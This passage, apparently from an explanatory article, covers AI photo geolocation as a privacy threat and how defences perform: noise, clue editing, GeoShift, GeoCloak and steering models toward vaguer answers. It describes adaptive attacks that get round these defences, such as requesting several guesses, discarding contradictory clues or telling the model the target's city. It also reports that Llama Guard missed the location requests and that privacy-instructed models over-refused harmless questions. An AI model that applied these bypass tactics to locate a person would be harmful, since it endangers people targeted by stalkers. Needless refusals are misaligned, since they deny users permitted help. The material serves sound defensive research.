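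Ganta and colleagues tested this on two collections of census records. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in both, and anonymised the samples separately so that everyone shared their visible details with at least four others. The secret was each person's occupation. Comparing the two samples revealed it exactly for about 12% of the shared people in one collection and 60% in the other. In the second collection, it narrowed the secret to four or fewer occupations for around 95% of them. The anonymisation methods worked as intended, but their designers hadn't planned for a second release.

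Someone posting a photo is in a similar position to the first hospital, because she can't know what her employer or relatives will publish later.

Differential privacy avoids having to predict what else an attacker might know. It applies to a randomised program A that computes something from a database, such as a count of patients with added noise. The program is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

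Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, changing Alice's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Her employer will draw nearly the same conclusions from this hospital's result whether or not it used her record, even if he knows all the other patients' records or later gets another hospital's data. The limit comes from the noise in the program, so it holds whatever he knows.

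If a database contains only one woman's photo, there are no other records to obscure it, and changing one record means replacing that photo with any other. With a small ε, differential privacy would then require the program to publish almost the same range of pictures whichever photo it started with. Her friends could learn almost nothing from the result, including what she looked like, which defeats the purpose of posting it. A developer could offer a weaker guarantee, for example by randomising only the background, but it wouldn't cover her face, her caption or her next post.

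Differential privacy also allows inferences that don't depend on the person's own record. To identify these, the EDPB suggests a similar comparison, which is to repeat the inference on a version of the data produced without that person. If the inference still works, it came from facts about people in general. Photo geolocation would usually fail this test, because even a model that can recognize every street in Sacramento has no basis for connecting a stranger with any of them without her picture.

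### Graded attackers

Testing only an attacker who is a stranger with one photo tells us too little, but assuming an attacker who knows everything can be just as unhelpful. Cummings and colleagues point out that differential privacy most naturally protects against someone who knows every record except one. They consider this attacker far too strong to guide practical choices about ε in many settings.

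In 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released data based on about 166,000 births, using an ε of 9.98. In theory, the release could multiply an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record by as much as 21,600. That limit is meaningless unless the chance without the release is below one in 21,600. The real danger may be much smaller, but we can't tell from the formula alone.

Cummings and colleagues instead describe attackers by what they know, what they can access and what they want, generally listing the options from strongest to weakest. For the birth data, they propose three attackers. A health organisation already holds complete records for part of the population and wants to reconstruct the rest. A chain of baby shops knows some details from its customers' purchases and wants to infer others. A curious individual has no records at all. They use these examples to show how to plan a test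 and don't report carrying out the attacks.

The plan compares each attacker with someone who has the same knowledge but can't see the release. Researchers could do the same for photos by testing a stranger with one picture, a follower who reads the whole account and a former partner who knows the target's town, each with and without the photo. The former partner would score almost 100% for naming the metropolitan area without the photo, so a model that could also name it would add almost nothing for him. If he knew only that the target was within 25 miles of a known point, a random guess would land within 1,850 feet of the target about once in 5,000 tries, so a model that did so one time in six would help him a great deal.

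### Two legal tests

Data protection law also has to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Its tests determine whether an organisation's data is anonymous, which a recognisable selfie plainly is not. They don't determine whether a selfie is safe to post, but they are still useful models because regulators had to choose an attacker who is neither helpless nor all-powerful.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, calls the attacker in its guidance a "motivated intruder". The guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to ordinary resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents. It includes generative AI chatbots among the sources the intruder may use. The guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025, so the details may change.

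The intruder in the ICO's guidance closely resembles the minimal-information attacker in skill and budget, but he may know far more about the target. The ICO expects him to question people who know about her, and tells organisations to consider his relationship to her and what he already knows. Its examples of intruders include estranged partners and stalkers. Under the guidance, a mere educated guess about someone's identity isn't a data protection risk, even if it turns out to be right.

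The GDPR uses a broader phrase, "means reasonably likely to be used". Under the text reproduced in DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Recital 26*, the test is whether the organisation or anyone else could identify a person by such means. Cost, time and available technology all matter, so the answer can change even if the data stays the same. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster still.

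The board also warns organisations against assuming that nobody would want to try. Its list of possible attackers ranges from friends and neighbours to cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, though not all are relevant in every case. An organisation can assess each relevant attacker separately, or start by ignoring the differences between them. The second approach is simpler and less likely to miss a danger, but it may treat some anonymous data as personal.

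Whether published information counts as personal data depends partly on its intended audience. The EDPB cites a case in which the EU's top court had to decide this question for a press release. Because the release was meant for journalists, the assessment had to consider investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. By the same logic, an assessment of a public photo should consider everyone who already knows the person in it, as well as strangers, because both are part of its audience.

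EU lawmakers have been reconsidering the definition of personal data. A European Commission proposal, as quoted by the National Law Review, would focus on what each holder of the data can do, so data wouldn't become personal for one holder merely because a later recipient might identify someone. The EDPB objected that this would narrow the law's protection. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) kept the "reasonably likely" wording. The dispute matters most for data that passes between organisations, since anyone can receive a public photo directly.

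### Matching the claim to the attacker

| Claim | Attacker needed | What else the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing GPS data doesn't make photos safe | A minimal-information attacker who succeeds | New photos and no accidental hints |
| People who know more can do at least as well | The same attacker, for an ideal opponent; informed attackers, for real ones | True and false hints, tested on the same photos |
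| Ordinary people can do this cheaply | Novices with a normal subscription | The full cost, including time spent checking answers |
| One model exposes more than another | Any attacker, as long as he is the same for both | The same photos, success threshold and treatment of refusals |
| This photo helps a former partner find her | Someone who already knows what he knows | Results with and without the photo |
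| A photo editor stops strangers | A stranger who knows about the editor and adapts to it | Several models and repeated attempts |
| This photo is safe to post | The strongest attacker she could plausibly face | Her other posts, and material other people have shared |
| This photo is safe whatever anyone knows or later publishes | An attacker with unlimited auxiliary information | A mathematical guarantee, which differential privacy can't give for a recognisable photo |

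## Protections tested against this attacker

A woman can't control what a stranger or a former partner already knows about her, but she can change a photo before posting it. She can hide clues to its location, add noise that confuses AI models, or edit the clues to suggest a different place. Researchers have mostly tested these protections against attackers who have only the altered photo, so the protections may be weaker in practice than the tests suggest. Even so, Luo and colleagues tested five defences on DoxBench, including two that restrict the model rather than change the photo, and none protected people reliably without making the photos or the models less useful.

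### Hiding the clues

Blurring a street sign helps only if the rest of the picture doesn't reveal the same location. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model placed a photo in Columbus, Ohio, mainly because it showed a cluster of luxury shops. When the researchers removed the most prominent shopfront, the model relied on other details and still answered Columbus. Luo and colleagues also found that blurring left models with other clues to the location.

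Xu and colleagues tested hiding the top-ranked clue in each of 172 DoxBench photos. When they covered it with a white patch, o3's accuracy at naming the city fell only from 28.64% to 25.41%, or about six photos. Blurring the same areas lowered it to 23.96%. But the paper gives the blur strength as 0.1, which would be almost invisible if the unit is pixels, so this may not be a fair test of blurring.

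Removing location clues from a photo seems to hide the street better than the city. Shi and colleagues erased revealing details and filled the gaps with plausible background. The share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 16.95% to 10.86%, but the share within 25 km fell only from 48.38% to 44.00%. The rest of the scene still suggests the wider area.

Hiding revealing details works better when the tool checks the edited photo for remaining clues. VeilLens, the editor by Jin and colleagues, paints over revealing details, uses a model to test what can still be inferred, and then looks for clues it missed. On 100 street photos, the share that an attacking model placed within 1 km fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three. In half of the photos, the edits still covered less than 10% of the picture after three rounds.

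### Adding noise

Random noise makes a photo grainier without targeting any specific clue. In Xu and colleagues' test, it lowered GPT-5's city accuracy only from 32.16% to 30.63%, and its street accuracy rose from 13.45% to 16.76%. Claude Opus 4's city accuracy fell further, from 21.14% to 11.93%. Luo and colleagues found that random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture, and even then the results were unstable.

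Adversarial noise is a pattern calculated to make a model misread an image. Designers calculate it using freely available models and hope it also works on the attacker's model. Luo and colleagues used noise designed to make models refuse to answer. It suppressed useful answers about location but also made the models worse at reading text and answering ordinary questions about the picture.

*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, introduces a more selective method called ReasonBreak. It divides a photo into as many as 64 blocks and identifies the geographic clues in each one, such as a style of architecture. For each block, it searches a collection of real images for the one least related to the clues in it. A trained network then turns that image's numerical description into a faint pattern that changes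 no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255.

The paper reports that ReasonBreak's noise eliminated 33.8% of previously correct guesses at neighbourhood level, averaged over seven models. The best rival method eliminated 19.4%. At street level, ReasonBreak's average was 33.5%, but one model's score of 58.3% is consistent with seven out of just 12 photos, and the average without that model is 29.4%. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 10% to 14% of their correct guesses about the metropolitan area, so the protection would barely hinder an attacker who wanted to know roughly where someone was.

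Zhang, Wang and colleagues found only two photos on which ReasonBreak failed against all seven models, and both contained readable text that revealed the location. That count overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one model to succeed. The two failures still show a limit of faint noise, which leaves signs readable to both people and models.

Stronger noise protects better but makes the photo look less natural. In Xu and colleagues' test, a method called M-Attack cut GPT-5's city-level accuracy to 8.80%. Twenty volunteers judged 2.4% of the M-Attack images natural-looking, compared with 98.1% of the originals.

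Jin and colleagues compared several protections on the same 500 European street photos. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest attacker overall in their test, still came close to the true location.

| Protection | Within 0.5 km | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 74.4% |
| Blurring text | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial noise made with scene-recognition models (MM-PGD) | 30.4% | 60.8% |
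| Random noise | 28.0% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial noise aimed at geographic clues (GeoShield) | 25.2% | 49.8% |
| One instruction to an image editor (GPT-Image-2) | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% |

Random noise did better here than in Xu and colleagues' test, perhaps because Jin and colleagues used a different kind, which replaced a tenth of the pixels with values from a blurred copy. The two methods that repainted parts of the scene did best. VeilLens did only slightly better than a single instruction to a commercial image editor, but it changed about 20% of the pixels, while the editor changed nearly all of them.

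### How GeoShift moves a photo

GeoShift, a defence by Shi and colleagues, steers the attacker to a wrong location instead of trying to keep him from inferring any location. It starts with the original photo and its true location and works in three stages.

A model first lists the features that would be hard to change, such as climate, terrain, vegetation and building density, and picks a false location that shares them. It then lists the small clues it could change and plans a few edits that fit the false location. An image editor makes the edits. The plan can also include a faint watermark naming the false location. The watermark changes brightness by no more than eight levels, so a person would probably miss it, but a model may read it.

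In one of the paper's examples, GeoShift edits a photo of a ship in San Diego so that it appears to have been taken in Sydney. It changes the ship's name from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replaces "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and "California" with "Australia" in other text, and swaps the American flag for an Australian one. It also adds a watermark with a Sydney location and a date.

When Gemini-3-Flash planned the edits, the number of photos that GeoTrace placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 135 (25.71%) to 20 (3.81%) if the attacker also used Gemini-3-Flash, and from 89 (16.95%) to 13 (2.48%) if the attacker used GPT-5-mini. The median error for the attacker using Gemini-3-Flash rose from about 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting a photo took about 36 seconds and cost about six cents.

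Planning which clues to change matters more than any single technique. With the watermark alone, GPT-5-mini still located 15.62% of photos to within 1 km. Telling an image editor to make the scene resemble the same false location, without such a plan, left 9.52% located to within 1 km and distorted the pictures much more.

GeoShift is weaker at hiding the broad region. GPT-5-mini still placed 58.86% of the protected photos within 2,500 km of their true locations, compared with 87.05% of the originals. GeoShift keeps the climate and landscape so that the edits look plausible, but these features also help a model guess the region.

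### The two GeoCloaks

The GeoCloak that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026 changes a single clue. It uses o3 to rank the clues in a photo, favouring small, informative ones. It then makes three versions of the photo, one with the top clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading clue added. It has o3 guess where each version was taken and keeps the one that moves o3's answer furthest. The tool doesn't need to know the true location.

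GPT-5, which was not used to choose the edits, named the right city for 32.16% of the original photos and 9.46% of the protected ones. It still named the right state for 60.72% of the protected photos, down from 91.32% of the originals. The volunteers judged 85.4% of GeoCloak's pictures natural.

Misleading the attacker worked better than hiding the clue. o3 named the right city 22.13% of the time when the tool always removed the clue, 15.39% when it always replaced the clue, and 13.24% when it always added one. Choosing the best version for each photo lowered this to 9.35%, though o3 was both the judge and the attacker in this comparison. GeoCloak was less effective on 600 street views from 60 cities, where it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's city accuracy from 67.33% to 26.38%.

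The other GeoCloak, released by Wu and colleagues in October 2026, works on a photo for up to 20 rounds. One part of the system lists clues and predicts the location, and another edits the clues or adds adversarial noise. The system undoes any change that alters the main objects or makes the picture too different from the original. It normally stops when its own model predicts the wrong country.

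Across 11 combinations of models and attack methods, average city accuracy fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest attacker, fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. GeoShield's adversarial noise reduced the average to only 19.7%. Protecting a typical photo took 8.3 minutes and cost 32 cents, which seems reasonable for one worrying picture but slow for a holiday album.

Editing reduced the attacker's accuracy more than noise did. On one of the four photo collections, average city accuracy fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with edits alone, 15.4% with noise alone and 4.0% with both. Noise might have worked better without the limit on how much it could change the picture, but fewer people would then want to post the result.

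Using these editors carries its own privacy risk. GeoShift needs the original photo and its true location, as does Wu and colleagues' GeoCloak, so someone who runs either through a commercial service gives a company the information she wants to keep from strangers. Wu and colleagues also tested a version built from open models, which she or an organisation she trusts could run. It lowered accuracy on the same collection to 7.4%, a fairly small loss of protection.

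### Attackers who suspect an edit

Shi and colleagues tested three attackers who knew how GeoShift works. One told the model to compare the overall scene with similar places instead of relying on small details. This raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate within 1 km from 3.81% to 5.71%, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate.

Another attacker asked for three locations and succeeded if any was close. GPT-5-mini's success rate within 25 km rose from 9.14% to 27.05%, and its success rate within 1 km rose from 2.48% to 5.14%. Extra guesses would produce some of that gain with any photo, but a stalker may be willing to check three places.

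The third attacker told the model to find clues that contradicted each other and discard the suspicious ones. This helped less than asking for three locations, but it reduced Gemini's median error from 1,156 km to 749 km.

A model may detect the contradictions without being prompted to check for them. In 65% of the failures that Shi and colleagues examined, the attacking model detected conflicting clues and rejected the edits. In the other 35%, the scene contained something too distinctive to disguise with small changes. These percentages would correspond to 13 and 7 of the 20 photos that Gemini still placed within 1 km.

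Wu and colleagues also warned five models that a photo might contain manipulated clues. City accuracy rose from 11.1% to 15.9% on protected photos and fell from 43.4% to 41.6% on unprotected ones. They argue that the warning is of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know whether a photo has been edited. But it would raise his average accuracy if more than about 27% of the photos he looked at were protected. He could also query a model with and without the warning and compare the answers.

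Two cruder approaches helped the attacker little. JPEG compression, which can damage fine noise, raised average city accuracy on the protected photos only from 11.1% to 11.5%. Training a small open model on protected photos with their true locations raised its accuracy from 6.4% to 11.3%, still less than half of its 24.5% on unprotected photos. Such training is also well beyond the non-expert attacker in DoxBench.

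### Attackers who already know the city

All of these attackers know something about the defence but nothing about the target. None of these papers measures what happens when the attacker already knows the target's city, so the argument here is based on reasoning rather than a test result.

Suppose the woman who took the ship photo lives in San Diego. A stranger who sees only the edited version may believe she was in Sydney. A man who knows her home city from an IP address, her friends or another post has to consider whether she travelled or the photo was edited. If she posted from a San Diego café an hour earlier, he can rule out the trip.

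The contradiction then helps the attacker, because it suggests that the target had a reason to hide this location and shows him which parts of the picture to distrust. He can tell the model that the photo comes from San Diego and ask it to ignore anything Australian, leaving it with the remaining real clues.

He still doesn't get the original clues back. If GeoShift replaced the only legible street sign, knowing that the new sign is false doesn't reveal the original street name. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who discard suspicious clues. For the informed attacker, a false sign is much like a patch over the real one, so GeoShift may protect the woman about as well as hiding the clue would. In Shi and colleagues' test, the model still located 10.86% of photos to within 1 km when clues were hidden, compared with 2.48% when GeoShift was used. An attacker who knew the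 city could do better than 10.86%, because the model in that test had to search the whole world.

The edit could still work if the woman often travels, or if the attacker's information is old. It is least convincing when she posts often and rarely leaves the city. Editing every photo to point to Sydney doesn't solve the problem, because her friends and IP address may still point to San Diego.

A false street in the right city would be harder to detect because it would match what a former partner already knows, and it could still send him to the wrong neighbourhood. But it would also reveal the city to a stranger, so she would have to decide which of them worries her more.

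The current tests discourage this kind of protection. Xu and colleagues' tool keeps the version that moves the answer furthest, and in their main tests Wu and colleagues aim for an answer in the wrong country. Both papers also count the right city as a success for the attacker. Designing a tool to do well on these measures will favor distant false locations, which someone who knows the target can reject most easily.

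Noise has a different weakness against this attacker, because it is meant to fool models and he may not need one. A former husband, for example, can recognise the bakery on the corner in a slightly grainy picture. Hiding the bakery would work against him as well as against a model, provided nothing else in the picture looks familiar.

Researchers could test much of this by telling the model the true city, then rerunning the photos with false clues alongside photos with the clues only removed. The comparison would show whether the false clues still add any protection.

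### Limits inside the model

A model that declines to name a place leaves no false clue for an informed attacker to notice. But this protection works only if the attacker uses a model that has it. As Wu and colleagues point out, the attacker can switch to one that doesn't, and the person in the photo has no control over that choice.

Luo and colleagues tested two model-side defences, and both did badly. Llama Guard 4, a Meta model that screens requests for harmful content, consistently labelled the location requests as safe. When models were given written instructions to protect privacy, they refused too many harmless questions and still answered some risky ones.

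A model that refused every question about location couldn't help someone identify a famous bridge. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (October 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues try to match how much detail a model gives about a location to the picture. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory that judges whether sharing information is appropriate in its context. By that standard, a model might give the exact location of a landmark but withhold that of a private house.

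The tests use 1,198 photos that people had sorted into three levels by how precisely the model may state the location. At the most restrictive level, the model should give no location, or one broader than a country. At the middle level it may name the country or city, and at the most permissive level it may give an exact place.

Chen and colleagues found that a model's internal activity often indicates the right level better than its answer does. For one small Qwen model, a simple readout taken before the model began to answer picked the right level for 58.8% of photos, while its answers were at the right level for only 39.9%. Their method uses this signal to choose a level for each photo. It then adjusts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with vaguer answers if the level is restrictive, or more detailed ones if it is permissive. It makes no adjustment for the middle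 level.

Adjusting four open-weight models raised the share of answers at the right level of detail from 33.0–47.3% to 54.1–58.5%. Adding a written privacy policy to the instructions changed little. The adjusted models still gave too much detail in 17–31% of answers, which is a high failure rate if the photo shows someone's home.

The results on DoxBench were weaker. Chen and colleagues assigned photos of private spaces to the restrictive level, photos of people in public places to the middle level, and photos without people or private spaces to the permissive level. The four adjusted models got the level right for 29.7% to 44.0% of the photos. A model that refused every question would have scored about 64%, because 65 of the 101 test photos belonged at the restrictive level, but it would also have refused the harmless questions that the method is meant to let models answer.

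The method changes the model's internal activity, so only whoever runs the model can apply it. An attacker running his own copy could leave it out.

The method uses the picture to decide how precise a location to give and deliberately ignores how the question is worded. This makes it harder to get an exact location by rephrasing the question, but it also means a stalker gets the same answer as someone with a harmless reason to ask. For a photo of someone in a public square, the model names only the city. That doesn't help a former partner who already knows the city, but it may be all a phisher wants.

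Telling a stalker from a legitimate user requires knowing whether the person asking took the photo or has permission to locate it, how they are connected to anyone in it, what they already know, and why they are asking. The photo doesn't contain this information, and a stalker can lie about all of it. A provider could ask for the original file as evidence that the person took the photo, but that file often contains the GPS coordinates, in which case its owner wouldn't need the model to locate it.
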